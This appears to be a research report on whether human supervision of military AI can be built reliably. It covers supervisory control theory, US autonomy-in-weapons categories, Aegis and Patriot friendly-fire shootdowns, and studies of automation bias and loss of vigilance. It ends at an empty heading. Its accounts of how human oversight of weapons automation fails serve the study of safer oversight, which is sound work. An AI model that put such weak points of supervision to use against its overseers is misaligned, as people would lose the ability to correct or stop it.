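# Human-supervised military AI: what is known about building it reliably, and what research is missing

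## What human supervision of military AI means, and what would count as knowing how to build it

Human supervision of military AI means that software does part of the work of using force (finding aircraft, identifying them, ranking them as threats, steering a weapon) while a person watches it and can approve, correct or stop what it does. Armed forces promise this supervision for systems that recommend targets, plans and engagements, but it is unclear whether anyone knows how to design, test and certify a system so that the supervision works.

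Suppose a watch officer sits at an air-defence console. Radar picks up an aircraft eighty kilometres away, descending and not answering the coded radio challenge to which friendly military aircraft reply automatically. An AI system compares the track with patterns it has learned and labels the aircraft hostile with 94 per cent confidence. The officer has about a minute to approve the label, which launches a missile, or reject it, which lets the aircraft keep coming. The aircraft might be a bomber or an airliner that has strayed from its route.

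The officer here is the operator, who supervises the machine while it is being used. The commander who authorised that use is a different person and may not be watching.

### Supervisory control and decision support

Engineers call the officer's job supervisory control, in which a machine does the task and a person sets its goals, watches it and can step in. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, contributed most to the idea. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, traces it to his interest in spaceflight. A radio command can take minutes or hours to reach a distant spacecraft, so nobody on the ground can steer it from moment to moment, and the craft needs some intelligence of its own. In Sheridan's 1992 definition, one or more operators continually program a computer and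 receive information from it, and the computer connects to the process under control through its own sensors and actuators.

Sheridan gave the supervisor five functions: to plan what the machine will do, teach it (set its mode and parameters), monitor it, intervene when it goes wrong, and learn from the result before planning again. The watch officer's minute leaves time only for monitoring and intervening. The planning and teaching were done before the watch began, when somebody chose the airspace to defend and loaded the criteria for "hostile", and somebody should review the recordings afterward to learn from them.

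*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) distinguishes a strict and a loose sense of supervisory control. In the strict sense, the computer closes a control loop itself, which means it measures, acts and measures again without waiting for anyone. In the loose sense, the computer processes data for display and turns the operator's broad commands into detailed actions. An AI system that labels aircraft and then waits for a person to decide is closer to the loose sense. It is a decision-support system, which is software that ranks, recommends or drafts options for a person who makes the decision.

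A machine with a person in the loop does not act until that person approves, while a machine with a person on the loop acts unless the person stops it. These arrangements are adjacent on Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation. At step five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at step six, the operator has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer carries it out.

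An officer in the loop who stops paying attention launches nothing, so a real bomber gets through, while an inattentive officer on the loop permits every launch, including the one at the airliner. But an officer in the loop who approves each label out of habit makes the first arrangement work much like the second. Psychologists call this habit automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's recommendation, or on the absence of one, without enough checking.

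### The American weapon categories

The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, finds that international forums have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. The United States has its own definitions in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09.

| US category | What the weapon may do once active | In the watch officer's case |
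|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected | The missile waits for the officer's approval |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Select and engage targets itself, while an operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable | The missile launches unless the officer stops it |
| Autonomous | Select and engage targets with no further action by an operator | The missile launches whether or not anyone is watching |

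An operator-supervised weapon is a kind of autonomous weapon, and it differs from a semi-autonomous weapon in who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track, identify and prioritise possible targets, and choose when to fire, as long as an operator decides which of them to engage. A homing missile that needs no guidance after launch also counts as semi-autonomous, because a person chose its target beforehand. A "specific target group" has to be something like a particular flight of enemy aircraft, since a model of aircraft is too broad.

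These definitions specify who makes the decision but not how well that person has to make it. An officer who approves forty labels in a row without reading any of them still seems to be operating a semi-autonomous weapon.

A weapon's hardware also doesn't determine which category it belongs to. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril. The company has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, the operator still makes the final decision on each engagement, which puts a person in the loop. A change of orders could put the operator of the same drone back on the loop.

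Policy may be heading that way. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg account of the text published by NDTV, describes an expected shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Asked about it, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements could both be true if the official was describing current practice and the shift comes later, or if some of the actions AI would initiate don't count as "critical" decisions.

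The directive also has a gap that matters a great deal for AI, because it covers only weapon systems. Headquarters software that drafts a target list for someone else's aircraft would appear to fall outside it, however much the list shapes what the aircraft hit. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating that whole chain of software as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security points out that nobody can say where software agents (AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with tools and memory) belong in the present categories. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive, so the 2023 wording used here may change.

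### From sensor to effect

Information passes through a supervised system in roughly this order:

1. Sensors, such as the radar and the receiver that listens for friendly replies, produce measurements.
2. The recommending software turns the measurements into a track and a label.
3. The display shows some of this to the operator and leaves out the rest.
4. The operator approves, rejects, asks for more or does nothing.
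5. A run-time monitor, a simple and separately checked program, blocks or replaces any action that breaks a stated rule, for example a launch into a corridor reserved for airliners.
6. The effect follows: a missile leaves the rail, or it doesn't.

Not every system has a monitor, and a designer can put one elsewhere in the chain. Of these items, the people in the aircraft care only about the effect, and its reliability depends on everything above it.

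Some invented numbers show how. Of 1,000 aircraft that the software labels hostile, let ten be harmless, so that the labels are 99 per cent correct. An officer who rejects eight of the ten wrong labels has a catch rate of 80 per cent and lets two through. An officer who approves everything lets all ten through, with exactly the same software. In general, the share of hostile labels that ends in a wrong launch is

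e × (1 − c) × (1 − m)

where *e* is the share of labels that are wrong, *c* is the operator's catch rate, and *m* is the share of the operator's misses that the monitor blocks.

The formula is accurate only if *c*, the catch rate, is measured on the errors this software really makes. Cases that are hard for the software are often hard for the officer too. If the radar has merged two aircraft into one track, both rely on the same false picture, so a catch rate from an exercise with obvious mistakes will greatly overstate the system's reliability. An officer who catches eight bad labels but also wrongly rejects 3 per cent of the 990 correct ones lets about thirty enemy aircraft fly on.

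The Department of Defense also defines "failure" broadly, to include human error and faulty interaction between people and machines as well as software faults, jamming and decoys.

Chains also fail this way without AI. CNA (2018), a US research organisation that analyses military operations, describes a strike in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in February 2010. A Predator drone had followed a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. Analysts watching the video correctly told the drone's crew that children were present, but the warning never reached the troops on the ground, who had to decide on the strike. Helicopters fired on the convoy, causing twenty-three civilian casualties.

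CNA also cites a comparison in which drone strikes in Afghanistan caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of strikes by crewed aircraft, despite the drones' sharp imagery and small weapons. CNA attributes this to a complicated command structure and poor information sharing. The figure covers only one period of one war, so it is weak evidence about drones in general, but it illustrates the risk of judging a system by its best component.

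### Control before the last approval

If the whole chain matters, the decisions people make before it starts matter too. CNA argues that human control lies in planning, procedures and authorisation as much as in the trigger pull, and that relying on the trigger pull alone is a poor way to exercise it. Human misidentification was behind about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. When a Patriot air-defence battery shot down a Navy jet in 2003, the first missed chance to prevent it was the decision on where to place the battery.

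The positive evidence comes from the international force in Afghanistan after 2009. Its planners began to study normal civilian life in an area before an operation, and to place snipers in advance so that troops would have less need of artillery or bombs. This left soldiers with fewer judgments to make under pressure. The force caused fewer civilian casualties, apparently without making its missions less effective. Commanders changed guidance, training and planning together, so it is unclear which change was responsible, but the results make it hard to argue that only the final approval matters.

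Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, accept that at high levels of autonomy people exercise authority through design and authorisation, but they warn that moving judgment earlier removes deliberation at the point of action. They also observe that decision-support software can narrow the options before any person reviews them. A plan made days earlier can forbid launches near an airway, but it can't establish that a particular track is an airliner off its route. Early decisions reduce the number of errors that reach the officer, but someone or something still has to catch the rest. A force could also cite its planning meetings as human control while leaving the officer with a button to press and no time to decide.

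### People who check software, and software that checks people

That "something" also includes the reverse arrangement, which often goes by the same name. In supervisory control, software proposes or acts and a person looks for its mistakes, whereas here a program looks for the person's mistakes. Hawley and colleagues describe Sheridan's idea of a computer that "backs up" people and compensates when they falter. NDTV reports that some targeting experts hope for a mild version, in which software compares a proposed target with public maps and flags anything odd for human review. The strong version is an automatic override that takes the controls away from a pilot.

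Success in one arrangement proves little about the other. A program that checks people can work from a narrow rule, such as "do not hit the ground". A person who checks an AI system has to recognise kinds of errors that nobody listed in advance and, unlike the program, can get bored, perhaps after six hours without an error. One system may well contain both arrangements, with the run-time monitor checking the officer who checks the label.

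### Four tests of know-how

Building a supervised system once, and having nothing terrible happen, is weak evidence of knowing how to build one. Four tests ask for more.

The first is a record of the system, or one close to it, running under real conditions, with a count of the machine's errors and of how many the operators caught. The number of engagements matters as much as the years in service. After 300 engagements without a wrong one, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, at the usual 95 per cent confidence.

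The second is controlled experiments, in which researchers vary the display, the time available or the frequency of errors, and measure how the catch rate changes. Researchers still face the choice that Sheridan and Hennessy described: real operations, which allow little control; large simulations, which cost a lot; or small laboratory tasks, which may leave out the condition that matters. Sheridan and Hennessy also held that experienced subjects are essential, which rules out the cheapest volunteers.

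The third test is whether there is a repeatable engineering method, a written procedure that a second team could follow to build a system whose catch rate it could predict beforehand. In 1984 Sheridan and Hennessy called their own profession "neophytes" at designing systems in which a person oversees a computer-controlled process. In 2005 Hawley and colleagues wrote that in many settings, including air defence, there was still no good understanding of what the supervisor's role is, how to support it, or how to train people for it.

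The last element is a standard that an authority can use to certify a system, meaning to formally find that it meets a stated requirement for a stated use. The standard needs a pass mark, for instance that trained crews reject 95 per cent of wrong identifications within twenty seconds under listed conditions. The central American requirement is that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security notes that this phrase has no formal or agreed definition. The Department of Defense has assigned a senior official to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy in weapons, separately from its process for approving each system.

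A technology can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a weapon may serve for thirty years without anybody finding out why its crews were able to catch errors. The next design team would then know that the weapon had a good reputation, but not how to reproduce what its crews did.

Informed people disagree about whether the knowledge needed to build reliable human-supervised military AI already exists. Some say that air defence and aviation provide decades of experience with people supervising fast and dangerous automation, and that the main job is to apply it. Others say that present AI breaks the assumptions behind that experience, because a system that has learned its behaviour from data can fail in ways that neither its designers nor its operators have seen before.

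## Four decades of supervised air defence: Aegis and Patriot

Crews have operated two American supervised air-defence systems, Aegis and Patriot, since the 1980s. The Navy's Aegis runs the radars and missiles of a warship, and the Army's Patriot does the same for a battery on land. Each system can detect an aircraft or missile, identify it and fire at it while people watch. Both follow rules that engineers wrote rather than patterns learned from data.

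*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a Georgetown University study, compares Aegis and Patriot and finds that they have nearly the same range of automation settings. At the lowest setting, operators identify each radar track themselves from its position, speed, electronic emissions and reply to the friend-or-foe challenge. At higher settings, the software identifies tracks and ranks the threats, and an operator decides whether to fire. At the highest, the system fires at anything that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it. A crew at the same console can therefore be in the loop or on the loop, depending on the setting.

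Aegis and Patriot both have a good reputation, but crews have used both to shoot down the wrong aircraft. The best-documented losses are an Iranian airliner, a British fighter-bomber and two US Navy jets.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was inside Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, fighting Iranian boats. An Iraqi jet had struck another American ship a year earlier, and intelligence reports suggested that an attack might come that weekend. During the fighting, Iran Air Flight 655 took off and appeared on the ship's radar.

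The Aegis data were accurate and showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner does after take-off. But the crew reported that it was descending toward them and identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter. They decided to fire four minutes after the aircraft appeared, and two missiles killed all 290 people on board.

People still disagree about why a trained crew mistook a climbing aircraft for a diving one. *Machine Failing*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, collects the competing explanations. The Navy and Congress blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which a crew that expects an attack unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit. Later researchers put more weight on the display, which showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. Operators had to compare readings from different moments in their heads or on scratch paper during a fight. Matt Jaffe,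 an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier systems of this kind, had screamed at his boss in the 1970s about adding an indicator for this, but lost the argument. Some of the crew may also have misread the shrinking distance to the aircraft as a shrinking altitude.

Another possibility is that Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number to the one another American ship was using for it, and reassigned the old number to a Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone on Vincennes who asked about the old number would then have received a correct report about the descending Navy aircraft instead of the airliner.

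Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had identified Flight 655 as civilian, while Ding's account of the Navy's inquiry says only that the system's data were accurate. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the crew overrode a correct label. If Ding is right, they misread a correct measurement, or asked a reasonable question and got an answer about another aircraft. None of this looks like automation bias in the usual sense. The formula for wrong launches starts from the software's wrong labels, so it omits errors that a crew makes when the system's data are correct, and an error of that kind aboard Vincennes seems to have led to 290 deaths.

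### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

John Hawley, the engineering psychologist who co-wrote the Army's 2005 report on supervisory control, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains that engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where the stakes justified almost any risk of error. Patriot works lower down, in cluttered airspace where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

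That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode to fight Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step. The Army was very pleased with the result. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, official guidance made automatic mode the default.

The first loss came on March 23, 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, when a Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Such missiles home in on radars, so the battery appeared to be the target. Patriot's friend-or-foe equipment performed poorly, as it already had in exercises. The crew had about a minute to respond. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did, killing both airmen. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents a person confirmed the engagement in semi-automatic mode. The battery in the later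 shootdown was in automatic mode, so the Tornado case was presumably one of those. That would mean a person in the loop approved the wrong classification.

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

Commanders now wanted a chance to check a target before anything launched, so they told batteries to keep their launchers on standby while the rest of the system stayed in automatic mode. About a week after the F-16 incident, interference between Patriot radars produced a false track that the software classified as a ballistic missile. The battalion's tactical director gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning that crews should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired by itself. There was no ballistic missile for the interceptor to hit, and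 its seeker found a Navy F-18 instead. The pilot was killed.

So the precaution had turned an order to prepare into an order to shoot, and the tactical director either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought a reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, then withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get permission to fire, so this largely removed Patriot from the war. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

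### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Twenty-one years later, the Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy jet. The cruiser had one of the most modern versions of Aegis in service, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, along with networked sensors that Vincennes lacked. The ship was in charge of air defence for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman's strike group in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces in Yemen were firing drones and cruise missiles at American ships.

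On the night of December 21–22 Truman's aircraft attacked targets in Yemen, and the Houthis fired back sooner than expected. Gettysburg had taken no part in planning the strikes, and investigators found that members of its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

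Several of the systems used to track and identify aircraft were impaired. Link 16, the network over which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been failing for weeks and went down for about three hours that evening. The ship's friend-or-foe system malfunctioned. As the jets returned, Gettysburg had reduced its own radar coverage to land a helicopter, and the radar on a surveillance plane overhead was faulty. A new watch was also taking over in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew directs the ship in combat.

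Two Super Hornets returning to the carrier therefore appeared on Gettysburg's screens as "unknown". The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed and mistook the two contacts for anti-ship cruise missiles. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that those on watch did not know the friend-or-foe system had failed.

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship fired two missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time. The two people in the first jet ejected before one of the missiles hit it. The other missile passed a plane's length or two behind the second jet. The crew also targeted a third jet but held fire. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. The battle watch captain could have ordered a ceasefire but did not do so for almost five minutes.

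U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little training together, too little cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, which roughly means speaking up when the captain is about to make a mistake. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the investigators also faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. They called the commanding officer's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", and the Navy replaced him the following month. The fleet commander wrote that he had also failed, because he had not assessed the combined risk of faulty equipment and an unpractised group.

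The crew over-relied on the friend-or-foe system by assuming that it was working, so they treated the lack of a friendly reply as information about the aircraft when it was only a fault. As far as the public findings show, no machine had recommended the shot. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failure contributed to the incident, which is hard to reconcile with both its own list of failures and what Navy officials told TWZ. The officials said that the friend-or-foe problem affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

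Before the Navy published its findings, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, made a stronger accusation in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He claims the Navy delivered Gettysburg's software with serious faults and never told the ship about them. He also claims that one operator had earlier received a friendly reply from the jet, and that another recognised it by its radar emissions, but the report this operator sent by pushing a button got stuck in the computer. The fleet-wide software fault fits Eyer's account, but he does not name his informants, and the rest remains his claim.

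### Training and certifying the crews

In 2004 the commanding general at Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence, wanted to know how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and the question went to Hawley's laboratory. Hawley answers that people are very bad at staying alert for long periods when nothing happens, and that expecting them to do so is unrealistic.

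Hawley mostly blames what the Army did before that minute of panic. It had trusted Patriot naively and taught its crews to do the same. After 1991 it reduced its crews' experience and training. The remaining training was mostly drills, and the Army judged crews by whether they carried out the procedure correctly. Hawley calls the resulting operators "brittle", the word engineers use for software that handles expected cases but fails on unusual ones. Operators are kept at the console to handle those unusual cases. He writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

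He had said much of this in an unpublished 1992 paper that later became the 2005 report. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

Hawley first recommends accepting that the system makes mistakes, so that crews learn from experience when to trust it. He also wants long, hands-on training built around difficult cases, and wants developers to test designs with expert users while they can still change them. By 2017, he reports, the Army had accepted that Patriot is not always right, added more oversight of engagement decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in its courses and taught trainees to question the system's identifications. But it had not made training substantially longer or adopted the new methods he and others proposed, and it still moved people out of the job before they became proficient.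 Tests of new Patriot software still produced incidents like those of 2003, especially when a test departed from its script. Hawley gives no numbers for these tests, and the Army may have done more since 2017.

He asks for much better training, yet he writes that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for this job, and that it may be unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise a complex automated system reliably. If these doubts are justified, better training would reduce errors but would not make the operator a dependable safeguard.

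Certification, as the services practised it, is not enough to show that a crew is ready. Patriot training before 2003 aimed to get crews certified for the duty roster, and crews came to be considered ready if they executed drills successfully. Gettysburg was also certified before it deployed. Yet the Navy had cut a planned ten-day exercise with the strike group to two days because it was short of a refuelling ship, and in the 45 days before the shootdown Gettysburg operated with the group on only seven. A strike group official described the two days as working down a list, with no chance to try again when something failed. Eyer alleges that the ship qualified with a performance that would have failed it in the 2000s. A senior Navy official told Breaking Defense that commanders certify only units that are manned, trained and equipped for their mission, and said in the same briefing that 18,000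 posts at sea were vacant.

Penalties after the shootdown could include an operator losing their watch qualification until they requalify, according to Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. Requalifying would help if the test included a friendly jet whose reply never arrives. Neither Hawley nor the published accounts of Gettysburg mention a requirement that crews reject a minimum share of wrong identifications to qualify.

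### The Army's habits and the Navy's

Kahn and colleagues treat the two services as a natural comparison, in which organisations developed different attitudes to similar machines. The row on the structure of the automation also draws on Hawley.

| | Army with Patriot | Navy with Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Official preference | Automatic mode by default (2002 guidance) | Decisions by sailors, who can identify tracks by hand even when the automation is on |
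| Attitude in training | React quickly, fire early, trust the system | Expect equipment such as the friend-or-foe system to fail |
| Structure of the automation | Automatic mode is mostly all or nothing | Crews can switch on separate rules for challenging tracks, identifying them, clearing false ones and firing |
| Wrong aircraft shot down in the cases above | Tornado and F-18 (2003) | Flight 655 (1988) and F/A-18 (2024) |

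Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's policies can make automation bias more or less likely, and that favouring human control does not remove the risk. The last row of the table supports the second claim reasonably well. The claim about policies is plausible, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. The Navy training manual they quote dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it doesn't establish how the Navy had trained that crew. The jobs also differ in how much time they allow. The Vincennes crew had four minutes to decide, the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had one, and a ballistic missile may leave even less. Some of the Army's preference for automatic mode therefore comes from the speed of the targets. Hawley himself thinks a high level of automation is necessary against a mass missile attack, because people who insist on approving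 each shot could be overwhelmed.

The 1991 manual also warns sailors that the friend-or-foe equipment may be malfunctioning and advises them to send aircraft to look at the contact. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Eyer describes much the same rule on the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, when ships under attack had to kill anything they could not positively identify as friendly. If the standing instruction is to shoot unknown contacts, even a crew that completely distrusts its equipment can fire on a friend, so making the crew more sceptical of the software would not fix the problem.

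### Blaming the contract instead of the crew

Ding thinks that most explanations of these accidents start too late, with the people at the console. According to one study of military aviation mishaps, 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that matter for safety are made at the concept stage. American military software has mostly followed the waterfall model, in which the contractor writes requirements, then designs, builds, tests and delivers. The people who will use the system get a real say only near the end, when changing the basic design costs too much. They are left with confusing displays and hidden weaknesses that they could have pointed out, and sometimes with known faults that nobody fixes.

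Jaffe recalls that the Navy contributed to the Aegis software requirements only by reading a document and coming back for one meeting of a few hours. The 153-page official report on Vincennes never mentions RCA, which built Aegis. Testers had found before 2003 that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor taught crews about it. A Defense Science Board panel later wrote that it "remains puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a fix for the friend-or-foe problem.

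Ding's clearest example is from 1991, when Patriot failed to stop a Scud that hit an American barracks at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error in Patriot's computer had grown with every hour of continuous running, until the system could no longer track incoming missiles precisely. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they assumed that no crew would run the computer for so long without restarting it. Closer attention at the console would probably not have helped.

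But the argument has a selection problem. Ding chose accidents and then traced them to the waterfall model, which was the usual way to develop military software and so would also have been used for systems that never had such an accident. The cases show that bad development can cause a disaster, but not how much it raises the risk. His only contrasting case is Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit whose programmers repaired a flight-planning tool within hours during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Ding concedes that this was a single mission in which a software error would have had different consequences. Scheduling transport planes also has little in common with identifying a radar track in one minute.

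Ding emphasizes contracts and Hawley emphasizes crews, but they disagree less than this suggests. Hawley also complains about the "irreversible waterfall" of military procurement, and Ding relies on him for much of the Patriot case. The laboratory's study of the 2003 shootdowns began as an inquiry into operators' alertness and ended with a warning against blaming them too much. Ding and Hawley would probably still disagree about whether a better crew could have saved the aircraft with the same software. Ding doubts this in the Patriot case, because the operators had too little time and information to overrule the classification.

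Gettysburg is a harder case for Eyer because its software was faulty. But he writes that people on the carrier knew the jet was friendly, and that one of them said so over the air-defence radio circuit, though not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it. A crew that knew its friend-or-foe system was down would have had good reason to ask the carrier. Either training or a display that made the fault obvious might therefore have saved the aircraft. The investigators' findings don't show which would have worked better.

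### Four losses and no denominator

Patriot's record in 2003 is too small to show precisely how often supervision of this kind works. Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft. Ding counts 12 engagements and three friendly-fire incidents, though in one of the three Patriot was the victim. On Hawley's figures, 18 per cent of the engagements hit the wrong target, a very high error rate. But with only 11 engagements, the true rate could be between about 2 and 52 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval). Even that range is valid only if the engagements were independent and took place under the same conditions, and commanders changed the procedure between the two losses.

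The catch rate is even harder to recover, because when a crew rejects a bad label, no aircraft is lost and nobody investigates. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that Patriot's software wrongly labelled 20 friendly aircraft as targets in 2003 and crews rejected 18 of those labels. The catch rate would be 90 per cent. If the software made only two such errors and crews missed both, the catch rate would be zero. Either way, the record would show two lost aircraft and two investigations. Some accounts hint that crews often rejected bad labels. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in 1991, and Ding writes that pilots feared flying near Patriot batteries because the radars locked on to them so often. Nobody seems to have published a count.

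The Navy's recent fighting looks like a better source of numbers. More than 30 of its surface ships took part in sustained combat, and Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times by the time of the Gettysburg shootdown. Navy ships shot down one friendly jet over that period, but dividing that loss by the number of attacks doesn't give the chance of shooting down a friend. That chance depends on how many friendly aircraft fly past while the crew is under threat and how many of them the system fails to recognise. The Navy may well be able to work this out from its recordings, which would be more useful than another investigation of a single night.

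The record is unusually detailed about causes. Investigators traced the false ballistic missile of 2003 to interfering radars, and the failure at Dhahran to a timekeeping error. Years after Vincennes, a naval officer reconstructed how one track number might have passed from one aircraft to another. They could do this because people had written each of the systems' rules in a form that others could read. A system that has learned its behaviour from data has no such list of rules to check, so these accidents are probably among the easier ones to explain. Even in these cases, understanding a fault did not always lead to a fix.

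The detail does not amount to a design method either. Hawley writes that his profession is very good at predicting what kinds of error a badly designed system will provoke, but very weak at predicting how many there will be or when. Designers have only rules of thumb for fitting people and automation together, and they mostly have to find out by trial and error, once a prototype exists, whether they have succeeded. A team with that knowledge could avoid repeating Patriot's worst mistakes, but it could not promise in advance that crews will reject 95 per cent of wrong identifications. The legal standard was no more exact. Hawley notes that for some twenty years air-defence systems had to operate under "positive human control", which nobody clearly defined and which developers could satisfy with little more than having someone at the console.

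Hawley and Ding both argue that the old lessons apply to newer technology. They are probably right about the human side, because people have not become better at watching screens on which little happens. Hawley's advice that crews learn by experience when to trust the machine is more doubtful for newer systems. A Patriot operator who learned that the software sometimes mistakes an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile could use that knowledge for as long as the rule behind the mistake stayed in place, possibly for years. If engineers retrain an AI system every few months, its weaknesses may change each time, and the crew's experience could become outdated without anyone noticing. No Aegis or Patriot crew faced that problem in any of these cases.

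## How often people catch the machine's errors

Experimenters can measure the share of wrong recommendations that people catch, because they plant the errors themselves and know how many there are. The Patriot and Aegis records do not include this figure.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a proposed framework for research on human oversight, splits error detection into recognising that a system is behaving badly and deciding whether to override it. Suppose the watch officer notices something odd in 80 per cent of the software's wrong labels but overrides only three-quarters of those, giving a catch rate of 60 per cent. A better display might help the officer notice more errors, but it would do little for an officer who notices something odd and assumes the software must be right.

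### Why people miss errors

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers give operators a monitoring job that people do badly. Even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens, a problem psychologists call loss of vigilance. A force could relieve its operators every half hour, but each replacement would need time to learn what is in the sky, as the new watch aboard Gettysburg did.

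An attentive operator can still give in to automation bias, which produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the operator does nothing because the machine gave no warning. In an error of commission, the operator follows a wrong recommendation. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the UK Post Office, whose faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 local postmasters. The software's users accepted its figures despite substantial evidence against them, even though the figures implied that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft. Time pressure can't explain this error, because the users had far more than a minute to decide.

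People become more complacent as a machine becomes more reliable. In 2016 Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, tested the company's Autopilot and wrote that he had become so comfortable that he missed his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. Within weeks a Tesla driver who was watching a film died when Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. He had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Car drivers get no special training, so they are a weak guide to how military crews would behave, but McNeill presumably knew Autopilot's limits better than most users.

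Laboratory studies find the same pattern. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Better software can therefore lower the share of errors that people catch. If the share of wrong labels falls from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, but people catch 20 per cent of them instead of 60 per cent, as many errors get through as before.

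An operator who does notice a failure may have to take over a task that the machine has been doing for hours. Skills fade without practice, and someone who has only been watching needs time to work out what is happening. The main irony in Bainbridge's title is that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not automate, including responding to failures. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training that person.

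Onnasch and colleagues (2014) tested this trade-off in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. As automation took over more of a task, routine performance improved and workload fell. But when the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it performed worse and knew less about the situation. These losses were most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. For the watch officer, that boundary lies roughly between software that reports a descending aircraft with no friendly reply and software that recommends a launch.

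The boundary is based on only eighteen experiments on different tasks, so designers should treat it as a warning rather than a fixed rule. The result also doesn't mean that less automation is always safer. If failures are rare, the gains in routine performance may outweigh the worse recovery from failures, unless a single failure can be disastrous, such as the loss of an airliner.

Working with a machine may also damage the judgment needed to correct it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified items with the help of a biased AI and kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. In one of the three experiments, the errors did not decline as people continued alone, and also spread to ambiguous items. An officer who learned the job alongside faulty software might come to see some of its misidentifications as correct.

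### Experiments with military tasks

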